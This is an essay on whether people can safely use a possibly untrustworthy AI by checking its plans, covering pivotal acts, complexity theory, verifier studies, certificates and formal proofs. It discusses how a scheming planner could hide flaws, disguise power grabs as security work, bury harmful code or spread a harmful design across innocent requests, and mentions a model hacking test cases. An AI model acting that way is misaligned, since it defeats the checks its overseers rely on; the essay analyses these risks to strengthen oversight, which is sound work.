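# Checking an AI's plan instead of checking the AI that proposed it

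## The idea and the situation it is meant for

Checking an AI's plan is a way to use a very capable AI system before anyone has shown that the system is trustworthy. The AI writes a plan and predicts its effects. People study the plan and decide whether to accept it. If they do, they carry it out themselves with tools they already trust. Supporters hope that people can come to trust a plan on its merits without trusting the AI, as a mathematician can accept a proof from a known liar after checking every line.

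An AI able to design a large intervention, such as repairing a whole country's computer networks, may arrive before any accepted method of proving that it will not abuse the job. Developers and governments might then want to check its plan instead. Waiting for the proof is also risky if less careful groups are close behind.

### A short lead and an AI nobody can vouch for

The *lead* is the time before rivals can do what the leading developer can do now. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), the AI developer Anthropic estimated that many other companies would match its model Claude Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software, and Anthropic had not yet released it to the public. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, guessed in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that two years after one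 group is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. *AGI Ruin* is a list of reasons for pessimism on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Yudkowsky concludes from this that while only one or a few groups have such an AI, they must use it for a *pivotal act*, a single intervention large enough to stop others from building an AI that causes a global catastrophe. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He does not advocate doing this, and chose the example as a mild overestimate of the power a pivotal act requires. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, rejects the idea of a pivotal act in his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks well-behaved AI systems can reduce the danger through many contributions, including safety research and convincing demonstrations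 of the risk, none of which has to be decisive alone. He also expects states to see a laboratory with that much hard power as a mortal threat.

Both men assume that somebody has an AI worth listening to. The system that proposes the plan is called the *planner* here. The direct way to rely on it would be to *validate* it, which means gathering enough evidence about the system to act on its advice without checking each piece. *Scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of a hidden goal, makes this hard. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real-world incidents, defines scheming in nearly the same way, as "covert misalignment", and classes open misbehaviour as at most "scheming-related". *SchemeArena* (2026), a stress test for AI agents, uses a narrower definition: the agent must have a long-term goal of protecting itself or gaining power, and must deliberately hide what it is doing.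 Its guide for human annotators gives two examples that would be hard to notice in a plan to repair software: an agent that passes off a grab for power as "enhancing security", and one that adds needless complexity to code while supposedly fixing a bug.

A scheming planner that recognises a test behaves well in it, just as a trustworthy planner would, so a clean test record is weaker evidence of safety for an AI than for a bridge or a drug. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody can rely on an AI's behaviour to establish a fact that the AI might want to hide. Christiano is more hopeful and thinks researchers can study this sort of deception well before it becomes dangerous. However, that research takes time, and the lead may run out before it is finished.

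### From oracles to plan checks

The idea of taking advice from an AI without letting it act is older than today's systems. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) used the name Oracle AI for a system that affects the world only by answering questions. They found that even this narrow design was hard to control.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a more optimistic version of the argument the same year. In the passage reprinted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he compared a "tool" AI with Google Maps. Tools and agents both start by calculating which action would score best on some measure, given the data. An agent then executes that action, whereas a tool displays it with the likely intermediate outcomes and the next-best options, and the user decides. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect trickery from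 a tool, since it has no preference for a particular outcome.

Yudkowsky, in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), renamed this kind of AI a "planning Oracle" and described the parts that the short description leaves out. It needs one component that works out what the user wants, another that predicts consequences, a third that finds good plans without trying every possible one, and a fourth that explains the result to a person. Explaining the result is harder than it sounds. For example, the full explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move is a tree of billions of move sequences.

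The argument for checking plans keeps Karnofsky's division of labour but drops his assumption about motive, so the planner may well be scheming. Protection comes from the *plan check*, which is any procedure that accepts or rejects a plan by examining the plan rather than its author. Eric Drexler, of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, has described a similar organisation, which he calls an open agency. Generative models produce many competing plans, separate critics help to select among them, and other agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, under budgets and deadlines. The plans are readable text, and Drexler would treat a poorly explained one as a good candidate for rejection. His scheme is looser because AI systems may also carry out the plans.

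### What counts as a plan

A *plan*, in this argument, is a written course of action with its steps, the conditions for taking each, and the effects that the planner predicts. The document must include all of these, because the checker has to compare the steps with the predicted effects and cannot rely on the planner's promises alone. A summary is not enough either. *Tools versus agents* points out that an AI that needs only an approving reaction to its summaries could offer a plan to kill all humans under the heading "cure all humans".

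For a concrete case, take a government that wants to fix the software of its power grids, waterworks and hospitals before hostile AI systems can break in. The worry is a current one. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reported that infrastructure operators are running out of time. The government asks a planner for help and receives a patching plan with four steps:

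1. **Find.** The planner lists flaws in the software that operators run, each with a demonstration that an attacker could use it.
2. **Patch.** For each flaw the planner supplies a change to the code that removes it.
3. **Test.** Engineers install the patches on copies of the affected systems and run those copies under normal and emergency loads.
4. **Roll out.** Operators install the patches at a few sites, then at all of them, and restore the old version wherever service fails.

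The planner predicts two effects: attackers will have fewer usable flaws, and there will be no serious outages.

Riley (2026) reported in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that the conversion needed no human in the loop. An attacker can therefore use a published patch to find and exploit the flaw at any site that hasn't installed it yet. The roll-out schedule needs checking as much as the code, because a slow, staged roll-out guards against outages but leaves the last sites exposed for longer, while a fast one shortens the exposure but makes outages more likely.

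Large parts of such a plan are already under way. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) is a May progress report on the programme that gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview. By then, the model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of its finds as high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, with a little help from Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of these, or just over a quarter. They confirmed that 1,587 were real flaws and that 1,094 were high or critical. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. The patch count was early, since much of the customary 90 days for a fix remained, but some maintainers were already asking Anthropic to slow down.

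The first step of the patching plan can be checked without judging the model's character, because an outsider can try to reproduce each flaw it reports. A little under one in ten of those claims failed. The later steps are harder to check. Confirming that a patch closes a hole does not confirm that it does nothing else, and many Glasswing partners now use the model to write their patches. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, with power, water and healthcare among the new industries. TechInformed's *Anthropic’s Mythos rollout turns patch speed into a board test* reports that a week later the company launched a model of the same class, with safeguards, for general use. The selected defenders had by then had exclusive access to that class of model for about two months.

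A flawless patching plan would remove one of the easier ways for a dangerous AI to do harm. But it would not stop anyone from building such an AI, so it would not be a pivotal act in Yudkowsky's sense.

### Four forms a plan can take

How much a check has to cover depends on the form of the plan. A *fixed list of steps*, such as installing certain patches on certain machines in a set order, is the easiest to check. A checker can read it from top to bottom and know what people will do, though the list makes no allowance for surprises.

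A *conditional plan* specifies different actions for different circumstances. For example, operators might have to pause if one site in a hundred loses service, but skip the pause if attackers are already using the security flaw. Each yes-or-no condition can double the number of possible courses of events, so ten conditions allow up to 1,024 and twenty allow more than a million. The actual number is often lower because branches rejoin, but the checker has to establish that they do. There can also be a problem in a branch of the plan that nobody expects to reach.

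In a *plan containing AI-written software*, the step people read is short ("install the patch") and the substance is in the code. The second step of the patching plan is an example, as are the shields in Shirudo, an open-source tool for Linux computers. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026) describes how Shirudo uses AI-generated programs to block attacks without taking a service down. Such code is a conditional plan for a machine. It usually has far more branches than a document for people, and it runs without anyone approving the individual steps. If people install it unread, the AI is no longer only proposing a plan, because it is acting through the code it wrote. Yudkowsky's extreme case is an AI that hides the code for a new superintelligence inside the design it was asked for.

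The last step of a *plan that ends in another question* is to report the results to the planner and follow its new instructions. This step brings the planner back into the execution. The plan can be short and look harmless because it does not yet contain the important decisions. Checking the second answer as thoroughly as the first uses up more of the same lead, while checking it less thoroughly means trusting the planner. Over many rounds, a scheming planner could also learn what its checkers let through, or spread one harmful design over several requests that each look innocent.

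Earlier work on oracles ran into the same difficulty. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) presents two designs, one that rewards the oracle only when nobody reads its answer and one that limits it to a fixed set of allowed answers. The argument that they are safe depends on the tasks being episodic, meaning that each question is separate and the oracle has nothing to gain from later ones. A long series of linked questions about one roll-out makes that condition harder to meet. Drexler treats revision along the way as normal, with independent monitoring to guide it. That seems right for any project lasting months, but every revision needs its own check.

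### The argument in five premises

The argument's conclusion is that a developer can use the planner's work safely, and within the lead, without first validating the planner. It rests on five premises.

1. **The plan can be written out in full.** Everything that will affect the outcome is in the document, including the source code of any software and the conditions for stopping. If an essential part stays inside the planner, or exists only as a summary, people have checked something other than what they will do.

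2. **Checking the plan takes less time than validating the planner.** Otherwise the developer might as well validate the planner and get an adviser for every later problem too. There is a second limit as well: the check and the execution together have to fit inside the lead. A two-month check of a plan that takes a year to carry out is no use to a developer with nine months.

3. **The check catches the flaws that matter, including hidden ones.** An honest planner makes mistakes, and a scheming planner puts its flaws where it expects nobody to look. The relevant measure is the *false acceptance rate*, the share of flawed plans that a check lets through. A rate measured on honest mistakes may be far too rosy for deliberate ones.

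4. **People can carry out the plan without relying on the planner.** They need the skill, the equipment and some way to handle surprises. An operator whose pumps stop at three in the morning, and who can only ask the planner what to do, is relying on it at the worst possible moment.

5. **Some plan that passes is strong enough to matter.** For Yudkowsky that means strong enough for a pivotal act. On Christiano's view a plan could fall well short of that and still be worth having, provided it lowered the danger appreciably.

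The argument needs a single plan that meets all five premises, though meeting most of them is not hard. A fixed list of ten patches for one water company would probably meet the first four, but it would hardly change the world. A design for replacing the control software of every power grid might meet the fifth, but no team could get through the document in a year. Each extra month of checking also supports the third premise but weakens the second.

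People have long disagreed about whether such a plan exists. In June 2022, Yudkowsky said that people could not check any AI output powerful enough to save the world. Christiano replied that month that they probably could, because in almost every field of research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it.

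## Is checking a plan easier than finding one?

Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky depends on an idea usually shortened to "verification is easier than generation". Applied to plans, it means that someone who could never have written a good plan may still be able to tell that it is good. The idea has an exact form in computer science and a looser form from everyday experience. The exact form is more reliable but covers much less.

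### P, NP and answers that are easy to check

Suppose an engineer has 40 patches, some of which conflict with each other, and needs 20 that can all run together. There are about 138 billion ways to pick 20 patches from 40, but the engineer can check a proposed list of 20 by looking up 190 pairs. Clever search methods skip most of the combinations, but nobody has found one that stays fast in every case as the number of patches grows.

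A program is "fast" in the technical sense used here if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems where every "yes" answer has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. "Are there 20 compatible patches?" is in NP, and the colleague's list is the evidence. Every problem in P is also in NP. Whether every problem in NP is also in P is an open question, known as the P versus NP problem. Most researchers expect the answer to be no, which would mean that some solutions are quick to check but slow to find.

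John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), has pointed out that a difference between P and NP wouldn't show that checking is easier than finding in general. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so if P and NP differ, checking is easier than finding for some of those problems. Somebody still has to show that a plan for repairing a country's power grids is easy to check.

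### Planning in a simple formal model

Planning has its own exact result, which uses STRIPS, a planning language from 1971. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) defines the world in STRIPS as a list of facts, each true or false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the action is possible, and effects, which are the facts it changes. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes. The plan solves the problem if it ends in the goal state.

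A water company might describe a pumping station by whether the backup is ready, the pumps are running and the patch is installed. Stopping the pumps requires a ready backup, installing the patch requires stopped pumps, and restarting the pumps requires an installed patch. To check a plan, a program starts from the current facts, tests whether the first action's preconditions hold, updates the facts, and does the same for the next action. If the pumps are running and installing the patch comes first, the plan fails at its first step.

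Checking a 15-step plan takes 15 steps, but finding one by trying every sequence can take far longer. With 20 possible actions at each step, there are 20¹⁵ sequences, or about 3.3 × 10¹⁹. A computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about a thousand years to try them all.

Real planning software doesn't search that blindly, but no method is likely to be fast on every problem. Bylander (1994) showed in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any solution is *PSPACE-complete*. This means it is among the hardest problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A program can solve it with little memory by trying every possible halfway state, splitting each half in the same way, and storing only a few states at once. The problem is hard because a STRIPS action can imitate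 a single step of a computer, so a fast method for all planning problems would also quickly predict the outcome of any computation that fits in polynomial memory.

Planning stays this hard even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. But Bylander found easy cases, such as when actions have no preconditions. He also noted that nobody has proved that P and PSPACE are different, so the gap between finding and checking is again a very plausible conjecture.

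The result also means that checking a plan can take too long, because the plan itself can be very long. Thirty facts already allow about a billion states, and in the worst case the length of the shortest solution grows exponentially with the number of facts. Each step of such a plan is quick to simulate, but there are too many steps to simulate them all. Edelkamp and colleagues say the plan's length has to be polynomial for the check to be fast. They also show how much harder it is to prove something about all plans than to check one. In a simplified version of STRIPS with six facts, they found a problem whose shortest solution takes 39 actions, which a person could check by hand. A computer took about two weeks to confirm that no problem of that size needs a longer solution.

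Even for a short plan, 15 steps are enough only because the model already contains the information needed for the check. Bylander assumed full knowledge of the starting state and actions that always have their stated effects, and called such models "impoverished" compared with working planners. If the list of facts has no entry for "the emergency pumps still respond in time", no simulation will reveal that a patch slows them down. The goal must also be a list of facts, so "no serious outages" can't be checked until somebody defines a serious outage.

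Checking also gets harder when actions can fail. If each of 50 steps either works or doesn't, the chance that the whole plan succeeds can depend on 2⁵⁰ different histories, about a million billion. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998) found in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* that if evaluating a plan is complete for a class C, finding one is typically complete for NP^C, the problems that would be in NP if the checker could get instant answers to questions in C. For a fixed list of steps with certain effects, evaluation is in P and finding a reasonably short plan is NP-complete. With uncertain effects and no loops, finding a plan rises to NP^PP, where PP covers problems about whether most of a huge number of outcomes turn out a certain way.

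By this pattern, checking a plan is still easier than finding one, but it may no longer be easy. Uncertainty also favours plans that are harder to read. *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains* (2013) points out that a good conditional plan will often do better than any fixed order of steps.

### A program that halts

Wentworth gives a counterexample to the slogan that verification is easier than generation. Any programmer can write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, in a minute. But determining whether an arbitrary program halts is uncomputable, so no method can do it for every program.

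Several people replied that the comparison is unfair because the author may pick an easy program, while the checker has to handle every possible program. A checker can easily see that a program without loops or recursive calls halts. If someone submits a program that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and stops when it finds one, the checker can reject it and ask for another. The checker can also demand a proof that the program halts, and reject any proof that is too hard to follow.

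Another example from the discussion is that multiplying two large primes is quick, but deciding whether a large number is the product of exactly two primes is slow, as far as anyone knows, because it seems to require factoring the number. The check is quick if whoever supplies the number also supplies the two primes. The primes then serve as a *certificate*, extra output that lets a simple, trusted program confirm the result. A planner could supply certificates for some parts of a plan.

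A plan check doesn't need to judge every conceivable plan, because people can reject any plan they cannot confirm. Many websites already follow this policy. They don't accept raw HTML from visitors, because harmful code in it is hard to rule out, and offer a simpler format instead. Rejecting unconfirmed plans means losing some good ones, possibly including the most powerful.

However, refusal helps only if the checker notices a reason to refuse. A scheming planner would look for plans that seem perfectly clear but are flawed. The usual response is that a second reader can point out the flaw. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike considers a language model that writes an entire code base. People would miss many subtle bugs in it, but if another model flags a suspected bug, judging that claim is much easier than finding the bug. One participant in the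 halting discussion had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out. Someone who claims to have found a security hole in software can also settle the dispute by attacking the system to prove it.

This works well for confirming that a flaw exists, but much less well for confirming that there are no more. A team can fix one reported flaw after another without ever learning whether any remain. One commenter explained this using complexity classes. Whether a plan is free of hidden dangerous messages is roughly a *co-NP* question, the mirror image of NP: finding one such message proves that the answer is no, but a yes may have no short proof. Whether a series of steps is the first half of a strategy for taking over the world may be closer to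 PSPACE, because the checker would have to work out what could follow. In that case, checking a plan for the worst kind of flaw would be about as hard as planning.

### What reviewers and buyers can check

Christiano relies on practical experience in research and development rather than complexity theory. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he calls Yudkowsky's view of verification "probably wrong and clearly overconfident" but gives little argument for this. His everyday examples, from the discussion of Wentworth's halting program, are that reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into committing it.

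A sceptic can argue that these checks look good because so little depends on any one of them. If missing an error carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Optimists reply that delegation requires only a meaningful chance of catching a cheat. That may be enough for a long series of small jobs, but perhaps not for a nationwide roll-out, which happens once and where a missed flaw could cause damage at every site.

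Reviewers also know something about the author. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), distinguishes judging work by its output from judging it by the process that produced it. In practice people do both, and they usually have good evidence that a colleague was trying to do good research. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI, and a plan check deliberately does without it, so the track record of ordinary peer review probably overstates how well the check would work. Carlsmith is more optimistic about work that people can test by experiment or formal methods than about conceptual work, where they can do little except think it over. The patching plan includes many things people can test, such as whether a patched pump controller still starts the pumps.

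Wentworth's experience as a shopper has made him much more pessimistic. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he lists things in his house, such as a keyboard, a carpet and a refrigerator. He writes that if he thoroughly researched one at random, he would usually find a fault he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little incentive to fix faults that buyers overlook. A buyer can tell in seconds that a chair is comfortable, but may take months to connect a sore neck with the height of a screen. Wentworth expects alignment research by AI to have the same problem, doing well on everything people know to look for but having hidden faults elsewhere. He still thinks it has a real chance of working.

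A comment under the post goes further and claims that most real-world problems are not in NP. Suppose a hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product that works only if every part does. If the product fails, the person who built one of the connectors cannot tell, even afterwards, whether that part was to blame. Similarly, software tools can prove that a large piece of code from a contractor meets an exact description, but writing that description may take as much work as writing the code.

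Two objections to Wentworth seem right to me as far as they go, but neither rescues the plan check.

One commenter said that choosing the best refrigerator isn't a computational problem at all until someone defines "best", so it can't be a hard one. Checking a plan is unclear in the same way when the plan's goal is vague. Others said that a refrigerator with hidden faults is still better than one the buyer could build from scratch, and that the slogan means only that checking is easier than producing. But a government that has just installed a sabotaged patch in its power stations needed a check good enough to catch the sabotage, however hard it would have been to write its own plan.

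### Recognising every good plan or accepting no bad one

In 2022 Leike proposed aiming for a "minimal viable product" in alignment, an AI system just capable and safe enough to do alignment research, which could then help solve the rest of the problem. People would have to judge the research proposals it produced. Wentworth objected that selecting proposals because they look good to a reviewer also selects for proposals that fool the reviewer.

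The discussion that followed included a calculation with invented numbers. If 2²⁰⁰ possible texts would look like promising proposals to a human reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ of these are correct, then a promising text picked at random would be correct about once in 10³⁰ tries. But the same count applies to proposals by humans, and nobody concludes that practically all of those are convincing nonsense. Authors don't pick texts at random, so it matters more whether they find it easier to write a good proposal or a convincing fake. That depends on the check. A fake is probably easier if the reviewer has ten minutes, but honest work may soon become easier if well-informed critics have weeks to look for holes.

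AI systems have already learnt to exploit weak checks. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet's tendency to hack test cases among several worrying signs in early models trained with heavy reinforcement learning. He still thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable.

In the 2022 exchange, Leike distinguished two abilities involved in telling good proposals from bad, recognising every good proposal and accepting no bad one. Suppose a government receives 100 plans, of which 10 are sound. A check that accepts all 10 sound plans but also 10% of the flawed ones passes 9 flawed plans, so nearly half of the plans it accepts are flawed. A check that accepts only 2 of the sound plans and none of the flawed ones is far more useful, because the government needs just one plan.

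Leike argued that more computing power can make up for missed good proposals, since the AI can write more of them. But checking each plan also takes time. If a team needs two working days per plan, checking 100 plans takes 200 working days, which could use up the whole lead. And unless the false acceptance rate is zero, each additional plan is another chance for a flawed one to get through. Leike thought it unlikely that unaided people could reliably avoid accepting bad proposals, though he didn't rule it out for proposals from the first AI systems able to do useful alignment research. He was more optimistic about people with AI assistance.

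### Stronger authors make subtler mistakes

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how well AI models check each other's work. They tested 14 open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o on 12 benchmarks with 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Each model was both a generator, which solved problems, and a verifier, which read a solution, reasoned about it and judged it correct or incorrect. The researchers had the right answers, which the verifiers didn't see, and could count the mistakes.

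Verifiers were mostly good at accepting correct solutions, particularly on easy problems, but their ability to reject wrong ones depended heavily on which model had written them. The verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by a fairly weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, so the stronger model's errors were not simply errors on harder questions. The same pattern appeared in all three subject areas and for nearly all verifiers.

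The case studies suggest why a strong model's mistakes can be harder to catch. Weak models tend to contradict themselves, which gives the verifier something to notice. A strong model that overlooks a case early on carries the mistake through consistently, so its wrong solution is still well argued.

Using a stronger verifier helped less than one might expect. On hard mathematical problems, the average of the rates at which verifiers accepted correct solutions and rejected wrong ones levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for random guessing. When the solutions came from a strong generator, GPT-4o was hardly more useful as a filter than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Verifiers also tended to work out their own solution and compare it with the one they were given, which removes the advantage of checking over finding.

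These results count against the third premise, that the check catches the flaws that matter, because the planner would be a very strong generator. However, they come from exam-style questions and from models that are now well behind the best. Verifiers that reasoned longer did better, but stronger generators' errors were still harder to catch. The errors were also unintentional, rather than flaws that a model had tried to hide.

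In the study, Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 percentage points on fairly easy mathematical problems. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap fell to 2.5 points, because the smaller model's mistakes were easier to spot. A developer might therefore do better with the weakest planner that can handle the job than with the strongest one available.

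## Plans whose correctness a machine can check

Zhou and colleagues tested verifiers that had to judge arguments, and well-argued mistakes got past them. A certificate avoids this problem because a simple program checks it against fixed rules. If part of a plan comes with a certificate, people have to trust the program and the rules for that part, but not the planner.

### Five pumping stations, two nights

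Suppose a water company has to patch five pumping stations, A to E, over two nights. Some pairs of stations back each other up, and the company must never take both stations in a pair out of service on the same night. Mathematicians call this a graph colouring problem. Each station is a point, a line joins each backup pair, and every point needs one of two colours, one for each night, so that no line joins two points of the same colour.

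Suppose the pairs are A–B, B–C, C–D and D–E. The planner proposes A, C and E for the first night and B and D for the second. A program can confirm the schedule by checking that each of the four pairs is split between the two nights, and it doesn't matter how the planner found it.

Now the company connects E to A, and the planner answers that two nights are no longer enough. As a short proof, it gives the loop A–B–C–D–E–A. The nights have to alternate along the loop, which would put A and E on the same night, but they are now a pair and can't share one. The program only has to confirm that all five pairs are on the list and that five is odd. An old theorem guarantees that such an odd loop exists whenever two nights are too few.

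A *certifying algorithm* supplies evidence like this with every answer. Even if it contains bugs or its author is dishonest, a wrong answer fails the check. With three nights instead of two, a proposed schedule is still easy to check, but nobody knows a kind of short certificate that covers every "impossible" answer, and most researchers doubt that one exists. A company that only wants a schedule can do without such a certificate, unlike one that wants proof that no security holes remain.

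As in a STRIPS model, a missing fact goes unnoticed. If somebody left out the fact that A backs up C, the program will accept the first schedule, and a district may lose its water.

### Code that arrives with a proof

The computer scientist George Necula applied the same idea to software from untrusted sources in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). The recipient first publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only a certain block of memory. When a program arrives, the recipient's software lists the conditions under which the program obeys the policy, such as "at line 14, the index is smaller than the length of the block". The program's author must supply a formal proof that these conditions hold, and a small checker verifies each step. If someone alters the code in transit, the recipient rejects it unless the proof is still valid for the altered code, in which case that code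 also obeys the policy.

Necula and Peter Lee had already tried this on packet filters, small programs that sort network traffic inside an operating system. Their policy limited the memory a filter could access and required the filter to finish. Filters that passed could run at full speed, without the safety checks an operating system would normally make while they ran.

Finding the proof may be hard, but the author has to do it, which suits a government that has a tireless AI and few engineers. However, the policy covers only safety, so a filter can obey it and still discard the messages it should keep.

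### Proving the compiler or checking its output

Compiler engineers have long faced a choice much like the one between validating the planner and checking its plans. A compiler translates the source code programmers write into code a machine can run. It can introduce an error into a correct program, and hardly anybody reads the translated code.

One remedy is to prove, once, that the compiler translates every program correctly. Xavier Leroy and colleagues did this for most of CompCert, a C compiler. Users can then rely on every output, as they could with a validated planner. But the proof takes years of specialist work, and engineers have to revise it when they change the compiler.

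Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed the alternative in *Translation Validation* (1998), which leaves the compiler itself unproved. After each run, a separate program tries to prove that the output does what the source program requires. If the attempt fails, the engineers don't use the output, even though it may have been correct. In 2000, Necula built such a validator for the widely used GNU C compiler and tried it on large programs, including the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. He reported that building it took about as much effort as writing one of the compiler's many stages. It covered many, but not all, of the compiler's transformations.

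The two methods can also be combined. A compiler has to decide which values to keep in the processor's few fast storage slots, which is another graph colouring problem. In CompCert, an unproved program does the colouring, and a much simpler program, which Leroy proved correct, checks the result.

This history favours checking outputs when the system that produces them is complicated and changes often, as is true of AI systems. But checking a plan is harder than validating a translation in one respect. A translation validator has the source program, which defines exactly what the output must do. A plan to protect a country's waterworks has no such reference, so somebody has to write a *specification*, the exact statement of what a plan or program must and must not do, and the validator cannot check whether that specification is the right one.

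### What mathematics showed in 2026

The best evidence that certificates work when an AI writes them comes from mathematics, and some of it takes hardly any machinery to check. The Jacobian conjecture concerned maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. It held that if such a map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place, in a sense that the Jacobian determinant makes exact, then it never sends any two points to the same place. In July 2026 mathematicians using Anthropic's Claude Fable found a map in three dimensions that refutes it.

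Terence Tao went through the example on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). A short calculation shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere, as the conjecture's condition requires. It then remains to show that different points end up in the same place. Calling the inputs x, y and z, the first of the three outputs is

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy).

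At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), the two terms are −13/16 and 9/16, which add up to −1/4. The other two outputs are 0, so this point goes to (−1/4, 0, 0). The points (0, 0, −1/4) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also go there.

A brute-force search for the map looked hopeless because, by Tao's count, 1,299 coefficients of the determinant had to vanish, while a general polynomial of this degree has 120 coefficients to adjust. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) dates its check in the proof system Isabelle to July 20, the day of the announcement.

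Most proofs are much too long for this, so mathematicians increasingly use Lean for them, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its core program, the *kernel*, checks every step. On October 18, 2026, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof was in Lean the next day. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise groups to understand them. People could know that the theorem was true before they understood why. This gives some reason to hope that people can act on a planner's work without being as clever as the planner.

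At the start of August, OpenAI had released ten other results, on topics from sphere packing to the mathematics behind cryptography. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, finding the solutions took computing that would have cost a customer roughly $2,000. The model then wrote a Lean certificate for each argument. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that anyone checking whether the certificates prove the right things can read twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages.

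Translating a proof into Lean, or *formalising* it, used to take specialists months or years. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) reports formalising a 145-page paper of his own in about 36 hours. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a running column on mathematics and AI, reports that in September a swarm of Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in some 13 million lines of code, and that by November the job took 30 hours. While formalising one enormous theorem, the start-up Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers. All were minor, but human reviewers had missed them.

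Certificates don't yet cover everything that AI systems produce, even in mathematics. OpenAI released papers on another 372 open problems on October 6. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted complete Lean certificates for 42% of the results. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which the paper describes as normal for work at the frontier.

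### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement. A person still has to confirm that the statement means what people think it means. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this for its results.

Formal statements are sometimes easy to check. One 199-page paper in that release shows that a famous function in number theory has no zeros in a certain region. The formal statement of this result is nine lines long and takes the function's definition from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, so Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging the statement.

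But a short statement can also mislead. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) wrote a deliberately deceptive formal version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Instead of requiring two primes to add up to the target, the formal statement requires their sum minus the target to equal zero. The two requirements are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but subtraction on Lean's natural numbers never goes below zero. So 6 − 20 counts as 0, and the primes 3 and 3 pass as a solution for 20, as they do for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, since it does prove the formal statement. In a test of 999,998 even numbers, 3 and 3 added up to the target only for 6.

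A scheming planner could do the same with a patch, but testing the number 20 is enough to expose the trick. People who can't follow a specification in the abstract can still try it on cases where they know the right answer, and check that it rejects a few patches they have deliberately broken. These checks take little effort, though they won't catch every gap.

The certificate may also have little to do with the explanation that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 this equals −1 and the original equals 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot wrote a valid proof with the correct factors. Lean accepted it, and someone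 who saw only the acceptance might have concluded that the faulty proof was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. At one step, the written paper gives a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, whereas the closest Lean version needs five. They accept that Lean shows the theorem is correct, but object that this doesn't show the paper's written proof is correct. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem.

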